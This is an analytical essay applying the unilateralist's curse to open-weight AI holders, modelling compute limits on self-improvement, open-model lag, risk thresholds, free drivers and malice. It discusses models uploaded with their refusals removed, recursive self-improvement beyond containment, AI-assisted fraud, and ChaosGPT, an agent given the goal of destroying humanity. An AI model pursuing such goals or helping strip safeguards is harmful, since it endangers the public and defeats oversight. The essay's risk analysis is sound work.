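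Self-improvement takes far more than one running copy of a model. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought imagines labs running thousands or millions of AI researchers in parallel. These researchers would need computing power to run, and more for their experiments and for training the successor. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model in the billions of dollars. It counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much, three of them with little success. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, similarly counts two or perhaps three labs with both the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

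A formula helps to show how much a shortage of computing power matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labour includes work by both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power used for experiments. Doubling compute alone makes progress 37% faster, and doubling labour alone makes it 46% faster. Neither input can fully make up for a lack of the other, because progress requires both ideas and the compute to test them.

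Almost every holder has less than a thousandth of a leading lab's research compute. A holder with exactly a thousandth would progress 22 times more slowly than the lab, even with the same amount of research labour. But AI researchers also run on chips, so having less compute also limits a holder's research labour. If the holder had only a thousandth of the lab's labour too, it would progress a thousand times more slowly.

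These figures are rough. The formula describes changes in a lab's inputs, and nobody has tested it across a thousandfold difference. It also covers only new progress, and a holder could save a lot of time by copying what others have published. Still, I don't think any correction would make a hobbyist with a few servers a serious competitor.

It is also unclear whether the loop would sustain itself in the best-equipped labs. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to do so. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

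So the effective number of actors for this act is much closer to five than to 5,000. Open weights could still increase it, because some cloud companies and governments have large data centres but no leading model, and they could use a research-capable open-weight model instead. If the number able to act rose from five to 50, the even-odds value in the earlier model would move from −1.13 to −2.20, which is over 40% of the way to the value for 5,000 actors. A few dozen well-equipped holders would therefore be enough to make the problem substantially worse.

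### How far behind are open-weight models?

Holders can only do what their models are capable of, so it matters how quickly open-weight models catch up with the leading models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. In May 2026, Epoch put it at about four months.

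The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured the lag for cybersecurity. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports its finding that recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the difference was six to ten months. The analysis included 70 tests of specific, narrow skills. On these, the open-weight GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months before it. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the numbers are the institute's.)

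Hacking and research are different skills, and how far open models lag behind closed ones varies a good deal between capabilities. Bengio and colleagues give a range of three to twelve months on common benchmarks. On some tests there is hardly any gap. In OpenAI's August 2025 tests on practical questions about biological risk, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored just 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to Zhang. Within a day of its release, Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a leaderboard for one kind of programming, though its developer, Moonshot, says K3 still trails the best closed models overall.

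These figures are good evidence of a near-tie in general capability. They are weaker evidence of a near-tie in automating AI research, the capability that matters here, because none of them measures the lag in it.

The institute's comparison also starts from a closed model's release date, and labs have stronger models that they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's assessment covered three such models at Anthropic that finished training between July and October. The oldest had existed for more than three months when METR published in November. The lag behind the best model inside a lab is therefore longer than the lag behind the best released model.

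Even a short lag between closed and open-weight models might be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and argues that it has been stable for several years. If closed models were safe and open-weight ones dangerous, that would leave about six months to warn people and prepare. But the same article says that nobody currently knows how to make the closed models safe. The warning might also lack detail, since fully explaining a danger could provide the roadmap that McCandlish worries about.

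### The case that open-weight models are not the problem yet

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a LessWrong post of 24 November, makes the strongest denial. Its author discloses at the top that they work for a company that serves open-weight models. The company would presumably lose business if governments restricted those models, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

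The post starts from the view that the biggest problem humanity faces from AI is recursive self-improvement, which could continue until an AI is too powerful for anyone to contain. The urgent task is therefore to stop frontier development. The companies won't restrain themselves, so an outside authority has to force them, and the post points to a bill in the US Congress that would pause advanced development. A ban on open-weight models might sometimes be useful, but it isn't necessary for any of this and could be counterproductive.

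The post gives three reasons why open-weight models can wait:

- Current ones aren't intelligent enough to improve themselves, and can't work for long enough at a stretch.
- Developers outside the leading labs couldn't use them for this anyway, because research and training require vast amounts of computing power.
- The models inside the leading labs are far ahead, both in AI research and in general intelligence, and the gap is "probably" widening. For the last point the post links to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

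The claim about current models is almost certainly right. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. If Anthropic's unreleased models can't do this, a weaker open-weight model probably can't either. This may change, however, as the Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

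The claim about computing power is harder to assess, because METR's findings seem at first to count against it. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure uncertain. If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, a holder with a good enough model might be able to get much of the benefit without many chips.

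Tadepalli explains why this doesn't follow. The compute used to train a model is different from the compute researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments so that they can test their additional ideas. Accounting for that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. On this view, Anthropic got faster because it had both better AI and more chips for experiments, and a holder would have only the better AI.

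Anthropic's staff have also reported much larger gains in their own productivity than in the company's progress. In informal polls and interviews, those using the strongest internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. They may be exaggerating, or using the model for tasks that aren't very important. But we would also expect this gap if something other than labour, such as computing power, were limiting the company's progress.

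METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even if a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips faced no bottleneck, we could infer little about other holders. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes sceptics who criticise the missing data or argue that spending on compute has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. On balance, the claim that research needs vast compute looks sound, though outsiders can't check the best evidence.

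The claim about a widening gap goes further than METR's main finding, which concerns one company's pace. A faster leader widens the gap only if its followers don't speed up as much. Open-weight developers also use AI in their research, and they can learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a better one. Distillation is harder when a lab keeps the better model to itself.

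A widening gap in capability is still plausible, and it is compatible with the shrinking lag that the AI Security Institute found. The gap is the lag in months multiplied by how much closed models improve each month. If closed models used to improve by one unit a month and open-weight models were eight months behind, the middle of the institute's range for 2025, the gap was 8 units. If closed models now improve by 1.9 units a month and the lag has shrunk to five and a half months, the gap is about 10.5 units, so open-weight models are further behind in capability despite the shorter lag. This calculation combines a lag in hacking skills with a pace measured at Anthropic, so it shows only that the gap could widen while the lag shrinks.

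For the curse, the lag in months matters more than the size of the capability gap, because holders can do something dangerous once they reach the level at which it becomes possible, without matching the labs. A widening gap means the labs will have something much more powerful by then, but it doesn't keep holders from reaching that level.

In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If holders' models are about a year behind internal ones, holders could have models at that level by mid-2027.

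Having the same model wouldn't put a single holder in Anthropic's position. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.) That threshold describes a company with enough chips to turn better AI into faster progress, and the same model on a few rented servers would accelerate research very little.

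So danielms is probably right that thousands of holders aren't about to start thousands of intelligence explosions. But the three reasons are about self-improvement. They are much weaker grounds for dismissing the risks of sharing models without safeguards or publishing research, because those acts need far less computing power.

### What would make thousands of holders count

Thousands of people can already carry out those two acts, but there is not yet a model capable enough to make doing so very harmful, or a discovery important enough to be worth hiding. A single release could bring both. Running unsupervised agents would become a third such act once a failure in one place could reliably spread to others.

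Self-improvement would require a much larger change. Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The list is just as useful for describing well-meaning actors. A research-capable model could supply much of the technical sophistication and prior knowledge, and perhaps replace some of the organisational capacity, since one person could direct work that now takes a team. It would not provide a data centre or the money to rent one.

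Suppose a dangerous loop would cost a billion dollars at first, and thousands of holders could each afford to spend a million. The cost would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before each of them could run the loop alone. That would take a little over six years if the cost fell threefold every year, and three years if it fell tenfold. These rates are only illustrations, and AI research might itself speed up the decline. But at either rate, thousands of people could hold a research-capable model for years before many of them could do the most dangerous thing with it.

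Holders could try to get there sooner by pooling their computers. Thousands of small contributions might add up to a large project if training across scattered machines proved practical. But organizers would have to convince thousands of contributors, and those who think the project reckless can withhold their machines, as in the cooling scheme that needed aircraft from ten nations.

The quicker route is for one actor with a data centre to create the new model and publish it. The others would then need only enough hardware to run it, so the cost of creating it would no longer be a safeguard.

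## Why some holder goes ahead: error, values, self-interest and malice

Suppose four holders each upload a research-capable model with its refusals removed. One wrongly believes the upload will mostly help people defend their computers. Another agrees with the critics about what could go wrong and how likely it is, but thinks the benefits are worth the risk. A third expects to make money from it while other people bear most of the harm. The fourth hopes somebody will use the model to kill people.

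All four holders have put the same file online, and other people can do the same things with it whichever of them released it. But only the mistaken holder fits the original sense of the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning actors go wrong only through error. In a note, Bostrom and colleagues give two ways a self-interested actor can make the wrong decision from everyone else's point of view. What is good for the actor may be bad for the rest, or the actor may overestimate its own gain.

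The holder's reason makes no difference to the harm, but it makes a large difference to what could have prevented it.

| Reason | What better information would do | What could stop the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Correct the mistake | Persuasion |
| Values | Little, if the holder already knows the facts | A procedure for deciding that the holder accepts |
| Self-interest | Little, unless the harm would also reach the holder | Having to pay for the harm |
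| Malice | Help the holder choose a more harmful act | Lack of access, or the police |

### Adding thresholds to the model

In the basic model, every actor goes ahead when its estimate is above zero. Real holders want different margins of safety, so we can give each one a *go-ahead threshold*, the estimated value it requires before acting. Holder i then goes ahead if

V* + eᵢ > tᵢ

where eᵢ is the holder's estimate error and tᵢ is its threshold. A cautious holder has a positive threshold. A holder with a negative threshold will go ahead even with some initiatives that it expects to do net harm, as measured on the scale used for V*.

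A high tolerance for risk can produce a negative threshold. Consider an initiative that is equally likely to be worth +21 or −19, an average of +1. Suppose most people dislike a gamble that large and would subtract 3 for the risk, which makes the initiative worth −2 to everyone together. A holder that considers only the average values it at +1 and goes ahead. This holder judges the odds correctly but acts as if its threshold were −3.

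The holder could object that −2 isn't the true value, because it depends on other people's dislike of risk. Bostrom and colleagues stay neutral on how individual wellbeing adds up to the common good, and their model can't be used to decide which attitude to risk is right. In the model, though, when any of 5,000 holders can act alone, the boldest holder's attitude usually prevails.

Thresholds may also vary as much as errors do. If both independently follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, whether a holder acts depends on its error minus its threshold. That difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and every even-odds value in the basic model is multiplied by that factor. For five actors, the value moves from −1.13 to −1.60. For 5,000, it moves from −3.64 to −5.14, the same value as for five million actors who all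 have a threshold of zero. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 carries out an initiative worth −5 rises from 0.14% to 64%.

The holder who does this needn't be very unusual. On average, someone who goes ahead with an initiative worth −5 overestimates it by about 2.7 and has a threshold of about −2.7. Around 17 of the 5,000 holders make an error that large, and around 17 have a threshold that low. If everybody had a threshold of zero, a holder would go ahead only after an error of more than 5, and only about one person in 3.5 million makes an error that large.

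If all 5,000 holders shared everything they knew and arrived at an accurate estimate of V*, each would go ahead whenever V* was above its threshold. The thresholds would still have a standard deviation of 1, so the even-odds value would be −3.64, the same as when holders made errors but had identical thresholds. Removing the errors halves the combined variance of errors and thresholds, which reduces the standard deviation by only 29%.

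The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of variation in thresholds. In every row there are 5,000 holders, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 before they share information.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Even-odds value, each holder judging alone | Even-odds value, all information shared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4.06 | −1.82 |
| 1 | −5.14 | −3.64 |
| 2 | −8.13 | −7.27 |

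Sharing information solves the problem completely if everyone has a threshold of zero, but it helps very little if thresholds vary twice as much as errors. It is hard to tell which row best describes holders of AI models, because someone who underrates a danger looks much like someone who accepts it.

The table also assumes that optimism and boldness are unrelated, but people who want to go ahead may be quick to believe it is safe. If overestimates and low thresholds had a correlation of 0.5, the even-odds value for 5,000 holders judging alone would be −6.30 instead of −5.14.

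### The free driver

Economists have studied a related problem in which nobody makes an error. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers cooling the earth with aerosols, which a medium-sized economy could afford to do alone. He cites an estimate of around eight billion dollars a year. Each nation knows how much cooling it wants, but nations want different amounts.

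Shared goods usually suffer from free riders, who benefit while others pay. The problem here is a *free driver*, who supplies as much as they like because doing so costs almost nothing. Weitzman calls what they supply a "gob", because it can be good or bad depending on who receives it and how much there is.

If other nations can't reverse the cooling, the world gets the highest level that any nation wants. Suppose five equally populous nations want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling, and each loses 3 for every unit too many and 1 for every unit too few, the ratio Weitzman proposes. The best level is 1 unit, with a combined loss of 15. No cooling would be nearly as good, with a loss of 16. But the nation that wants 10 units supplies 10, and the combined loss is 102.

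The free-driver problem resembles the unilateralist's curse because an extreme member of the group decides for everybody. But a mistaken unilateralist would be glad to learn the truth, whereas a free driver already knows it and wants something different from the others. The right-hand column of the table above is in effect a yes-or-no version of Weitzman's problem, since only differences in thresholds remain. More research wouldn't help there. Weitzman instead proposes a vote in which any increase needs a three-quarters majority.

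### A laboratory test of free driving

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this prediction on students at the University of Bologna. They ran six sessions with 24 students in each. The students worked in teams of two, and each team chose how many units to produce. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

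Every team had an ideal total of 2, 6 or 10 units for its group. It started each round with 150 points, then lost 4 points for each unit it produced and 10 points for each unit by which the group's total differed from the team's ideal. After ten rounds in pairs, the teams played 15 rounds in groups of six, with two teams for each ideal.

A group of six teams earned the most points when it produced 6 units in total. For each further unit, up to 10, the two keenest teams gained 10 points each, the other four lost 10 points each, and the unit took 4 points to produce, so the group lost 24 points. But a keen team that produced the unit spent 4 points to gain 10, so the predicted total, in theory, was 10 units. The actual average was 9.8. The keenest teams produced 86% of the units, and the groups earned 82% of the points they could have.

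The rules and every team's ideal were public, so the teams had no hidden value to misjudge. Conflicting aims were enough to produce the excess. The experiment is therefore good evidence for free driving, but it doesn't test the curse.

In half the sessions, teams could also pay to cancel units that others had produced. This brought the average total down to 5.97, almost exactly the best level. Yet every kind of team earned fewer points per round on average.

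| Team's ideal total | Teams could only produce | Teams could also cancel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 115 | 23 |

The total varied widely around its average. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, zero or less in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. Groups earned 34% of what they could have, and most of the loss came from missing the best total rather than from the cost of producing and cancelling units. Missing the best total cost groups of six 44% of their possible earnings but pairs only 8%, because in the larger groups more teams were trying to guess what the others would do.

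Groups improved with practice, and Abatayo and colleagues think that letting teams communicate, which they didn't allow, would probably help. A few students playing for about twenty euros each are also very different from thousands of AI holders. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that holders with opposite aims would harmlessly cancel each other out.

### Private gain

In the experiment, each team cared about its own points. The threshold model can include this kind of self-interest too. Let b be the holder's private gain, and let w be the weight it gives to the initiative's effects on everyone. A perfect altruist has a w of 1, and most people have a lower one. The holder goes ahead if

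b + w(V* + eᵢ) > 0

which is the same as having a threshold of −b/w. If a holder stands to gain $1,000 and cares a tenth as much about everyone's losses as about its own gain, its threshold is −$10,000. A completely selfish holder counts only its own share of the harm. If all eight billion people share the harm equally, that holder's threshold is −$8 trillion.

The second threshold is one 800-millionth of the first, although both holders would gain the same amount. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 can't describe such differences well. Self-interest is more likely to produce the heavy tails that made large groups dangerous in the earlier calculations.

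A selfish holder's threshold is enormous only when little of the harm falls on that person. An initiative that would kill everyone would kill the holder too, and $1,000 would not compensate for that. So a selfish person may be careless about fraud against strangers but has a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that would include them, provided they see it coming.

### Races

When labs race by cutting safety work, fear of what rivals will do reinforces self-interest. Suppose two labs can each spend three months testing a new model or skip the tests. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one skips, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both skip, each gets 1. Skipping pays better whatever the other lab does, so both skip and get 1, although both know they would get 3 if they both tested.

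A lab in this position would welcome a binding agreement to test, whereas a mistaken unilateralist would oppose one because it would prevent something they believe is good. The race also depends on having rivals, but the unilateralist would go ahead even if nobody else could.

The two problems can occur together. Zhang points to competitive and geopolitical pressures that discourage any single developer from withholding its weights. A developer might publish both because it fears losing users to a rival and because it underestimates what people will do with the model. An agreement between the rivals would address the fear of losing users but not the underestimate.

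### Weakest links

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied shared goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells his main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dyke against the sea. The water comes in over the lowest dyke, so its height determines how well everyone is protected. Caution among holders works similarly when one careless act can cause the harm.

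Hirshleifer concludes that people are less tempted to shirk under the weakest-link rule than with ordinary public goods, because an islander who skimps on the dyke gets flooded too. They are more tempted than usual under a best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts and everyone else can leave the work to one person. Harrison and Hirshleifer report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* that their experiments strongly confirmed these predictions.

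The hope doesn't carry over well to thousands of holders. Islanders agree that a flood would be bad, but the curse arises when people disagree about whether an outcome would be bad. A unilateralist is like an islander who leaves a gap in the dyke because they think the crops need water. Unanimity is also less likely in a larger group. If each of 5,000 islanders is 99.9% likely to build properly, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is only 0.7%.

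Bostrom and colleagues also describe a reversed form of the curse, in which one actor can spoil an initiative that needs everybody. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he had to stay.

Brooks objects to the story of the dykes because an islander could build one around their own land and stop depending on the neighbours. Some harms from AI allow this kind of private protection. A company can harden its own servers against a new hacking tool, though this costs money, but someone worried about an engineered pandemic has fewer ways to protect themselves.

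### Malice and the vulnerable world

A malicious holder doesn't fit the threshold model. Lowering a holder's threshold makes it more willing to carry out every initiative, including the good ones, but someone who wants to do harm is more willing to act the worse an initiative looks. This person can also be wrong and release something that turns out to be harmless or even useful.

Well-meaning holders rarely carry out initiatives that are obviously terrible. If their errors and thresholds each have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that any of 5,000 holders would carry out an initiative worth −10 is less than one in 200 million. Like the earlier figures for very harmful initiatives, this depends on the bell curve. Malice removes this protection. If one person in 7,200 would cause a disaster on purpose, a random group of 5,000 holders has about a 50% chance of including at least one such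 person. The chance is 39% if the rate is one in 10,000, and 0.5% if it is one in a million.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom, one of the three philosophers who named the curse, later wrote about people who would deliberately cause a catastrophe. The paper's central claim, quoted in the forum summary *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent acts that almost everyone condemns or work together to solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

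The encyclopedia article *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes Bostrom's claim that, however immoral or self-defeating an action is, there is "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He calls these people the apocalyptic residual. His simplest example of the danger they pose is "easy nukes", a technology so destructive and easy to use that they would almost certainly devastate civilization with it.

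The unilateralist's curse would disappear if everybody had the same aims and judged correctly. But if nuclear weapons were easy to make, disaster would still happen even if nearly everybody shared the same aims and knew exactly how bad the outcome would be. Better information might even make disaster more likely, by showing the few with different aims what would do the most damage.

For open-weight AI, the harm also depends on ability, since someone who wants to destroy civilization may not know how. If only one in ten of these people could succeed, the 39% chance above would fall to about 5%. A more capable model might raise the share who could succeed. Holders also aren't a random sample of humanity, because someone planning an attack has a special reason to obtain the weights. We don't know how large either effect would be, so the percentages are only illustrations.

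### Evidence of error

Even specialists disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the group randomly assigned respondents different wordings of a question about extremely bad outcomes. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

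These answers concern AI as a whole, whereas a holder has to judge one particular step. We can't get the model's standard deviation from them, and part of the variation comes from the wording. But if specialists disagree this much, we should expect at least some of the thousands of holders to be badly mistaken.

Testing a model before using it won't necessarily correct the mistake. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. So a holder who runs a few tests and finds no problems might become more confident without learning much about whether the model is safe.

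### Evidence of different values

In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of those, 48% also gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Two people with that view could still disagree about whether to continue if only one of them is willing to accept a 5% chance of disaster.

Arguments about open weights often mix values with forecasts. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* warns that a wide variety of people will run powerful open models, many with little or no protection against losing control of them. It also reproduces a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027". He expects much more powerful closed models to be in use by the time a dangerous model becomes public. He thinks a terrorist group that tried to build a biological weapon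 with the public model would then probably be caught, though he says he isn't confident.

This disagreement is partly about facts, such as how far ahead the closed models will be and how quickly governments could use them for surveillance. But the essay also objects to global surveillance because it would compromise people's rights and freedoms, and it calls open models an important public good. Even if its author accepted Kokotajlo's forecast, those objections would remain.

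Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and, acting on their own judgment, published it in 1979. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They recognised that publication could help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb, but judged this risk acceptable.

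Bostrom and colleagues present the case as an example of the curse, though they think it may be too soon to say whether the decision was wrong. A difference in values could explain the decision at least as well. The staff had already considered the main danger, so reminding them of it would probably not have stopped them.

### Evidence of self-interest

Much of the documented misuse of AI is for financial gain. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to commit investment and romance fraud and to impersonate the police. It also cites a Google report about criminals preparing to attack many systems through a previously unknown software flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped develop the attack.

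Most of the documented cases involved closed models, although RUSI considers open-weight models easier to misuse. Criminals may prefer whichever model is most capable or convenient. But only the developers of closed models can watch for misuse and report it, so the public record probably understates the misuse of open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

These cases tell us more about motives than about the curse, since most fraud is cumulative.

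### Evidence of malice

None of the cases RUSI lists was an attempt to destroy civilization. The best-known attempt, which was closer to a stunt, came in April 2023, when an anonymous user gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity. Auto-GPT is an open-source program that made OpenAI's models work through a task in many steps. The user's version, named ChaosGPT, searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, posted threats on Twitter and did no real damage.

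We don't know whether the user who ran ChaosGPT was serious. If the model had been capable enough, this might not have mattered, because a joke can start the same process as a sincere attempt. ChaosGPT also relied on a closed model, and the developer could cut off its access. A holder of an open-weight model could repeat the experiment with a much better model and without relying on a developer for access.

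Any of the four reasons, not only malice, could explain the thousands of models online with their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's investigators had a good reason to want a model that wouldn't mistake their work for an attack. A hobbyist might think adults should decide for themselves what to ask, a company might want the customers that closed labs turn away, and somebody else might want help with a weapon. We can count the uploads to see how often people take this step, but we would need to know much more about the uploaders to say how many of them misjudged it.

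## Whether thousands of holders could correct for the curse

Among people who might upload a model without its refusals, those who misjudge the consequences in good faith have the most reason to want their judgment corrected. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for such people, under which each should act alone less often, by just enough to remove the group's bias if everyone did the same.

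The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways. Actors can share what they know before anyone decides. They can decide separately but discount their own estimates to allow for the curse. Or they can let the group decide and accept the result even if they disagree. The paper's examples mostly involve five actors, and with 5,000, some of these methods would work much better than others.

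### Sharing what holders know

If 5,000 holders pooled their estimates and acted on the average, their independent errors would almost cancel out. The standard deviation of the average's error would be 1/√5,000, or about 0.014, so the group could mistakenly approve only initiatives that do almost no harm. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start with the same beliefs, and who all know each other's conclusions, can't continue to disagree, which suggests that sharing should end disagreement altogether. Bostrom and colleagues mention the theorem but doubt that it helps much in practice, because people start with different beliefs and rarely know what others honestly think.

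Thousands of strangers face more basic obstacles. They may not know that the others exist, and in some cases they can't consult the others without carrying out the initiative. For example, a holder who has found a much faster way to train models can't ask 4,999 others whether to publish it without, in effect, publishing it.

A holder doesn't need to ask everyone. Suppose each holder asks ten others, chosen at random, and relies on the average of the eleven estimates. This divides the standard deviation of the error by √11, or about 3.3. The even-odds value for 5,000 holders then moves from −3.64 to −1.10, slightly better than the value for five labs that don't consult anyone.

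But people usually ask friends for advice rather than choosing advisers at random, and friends often make the same mistakes. If errors within each circle of eleven have a correlation of 0.5, the even-odds value is only −2.69, even when the circles are independent of one another. The calculation also assumes that holders give their own estimate no more weight than anyone else's, which would be hard for someone who has spent months on a plan. And if holders disagree about how much risk is acceptable, sharing information doesn't resolve that disagreement.

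### Discounting one's own estimate

A holder can also allow for the curse without talking to anyone. Suppose a holder thinks a one-shot initiative is worth +2. The holder's choice matters only if all the others decline, because otherwise someone else will carry it out anyway. The holder can therefore ask what the initiative is probably worth given that everyone else, with equally good judgment, has declined. The answer is usually well below +2. Auction bidders reason the same way when they bid less than their own estimate of an item's value.

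Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be in a simple case. They assume that the true values of initiatives follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and that actors' errors have the same spread. They then find the go-ahead threshold that would give the group the best average result if everybody used it. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Extending their calculation to 5,000 actors gives about 3.7.

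Each threshold is close to the average highest error in a group of that size, which is 0.56 for two actors, 1.03 for four and 3.68 for 5,000. In effect, each holder assumes their own estimate is the most inflated in the group and subtracts the usual amount of inflation.

| Number of actors | Optimal threshold | Chance that an initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that the group misses one worth +1 |
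|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 9% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | under 1% | under 0.1% |

A threshold of 3.7 would make each holder very cautious without making the group as a whole too cautious. Each of 5,000 holders would go ahead with about one in 200 initiatives, whereas someone who was the only possible actor would go ahead with half. But an initiative needs only one holder to act, and if it is worth +1, about 19 of the 5,000 will overestimate it by enough to do so.

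The large group makes the fewest mistakes. The highest of 5,000 normal errors is predictable, nearly always falling between 3.1 and 4.5 standard deviations, so subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate works well. In this model, thousands of actors are dangerous only if they fail to adjust for their number.

The right adjustment depends on facts that holders don't know. If they believed there were only 500 of them, they would set the threshold at about 3.0, and the even-odds value would be −0.6, which is a tolerable mistake. But if their errors were twice as large as they thought, a threshold of 3.7 would leave the even-odds value at −3.6, about the same as in the basic model with no discount. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier calculations, it would be −7.8. When tails are that heavy, an extremely high estimate is also a warning, because it is more likely to come from a blunder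 than from an extraordinarily good initiative.

Bostrom and colleagues consider this approach mostly impractical. People are bad at this kind of calculation, and the value of a real initiative is rarely a single number they could compare with a threshold.

### When everyone else has declined

The bell-curve model also assumes that some holders will have very strong evidence, but in many cases nobody does. In a note, Bostrom and colleagues give a simpler example in which each actor sees only a green or a red light. Suppose half of all initiatives are good, the light is right 75% of the time, and everyone wants to go ahead if the initiative is more likely to be good than harmful.

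Someone who sees a green light and knows nothing else should put the chance that the initiative is good at 75%. If there are three actors who each act on green, and the other two haven't acted, they must have seen red. Two red lights and one green lower the chance to 25%. With fifteen actors, fourteen of whom saw red, it is less than one in a million. So anyone who sees green should hold back.

But if everyone reasons like this, nobody acts whatever light they see, so a holder can't infer anything about the others' lights from their inaction. A holder who sees green is then back at 75% and should go ahead. But if everyone goes ahead on green, holding back becomes the better choice again.

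*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses the same circularity in juries. When a conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote guilty. Their votes would be strong evidence of guilt, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may vote to convict. The paper shows that unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

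*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a forum post, applies this analysis to the unilateralist's curse. One holder's decision to act is like one juror's vote to acquit, since either settles the matter for everybody. The post concludes that acting on one's own judgment alone is not generally an equilibrium, even for people who have no information about what the others think. (In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour while the others kept to theirs.)

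The way out of the circle is to act on a green light only some of the time. Let *a* be the probability of doing so. If the initiative is good, any other actor goes ahead with probability 0.75*a*, and if it is harmful, with probability 0.25*a*. A green light makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour. The inaction of the other N − 1 actors multiplies those odds by

[(1 − 0.75*a*) / (1 − 0.25*a*)]^(N − 1)

In equilibrium this factor is exactly one third. The evidence from the others' silence then cancels out the evidence from the green light, so the holder has no reason to prefer going ahead or holding back. Solving for *a* gives 15% with fifteen actors and 0.04% with 5,000. In the larger group, a holder who saw green would have to draw a random number between 1 and about 2,300 and go ahead only if it was 1.

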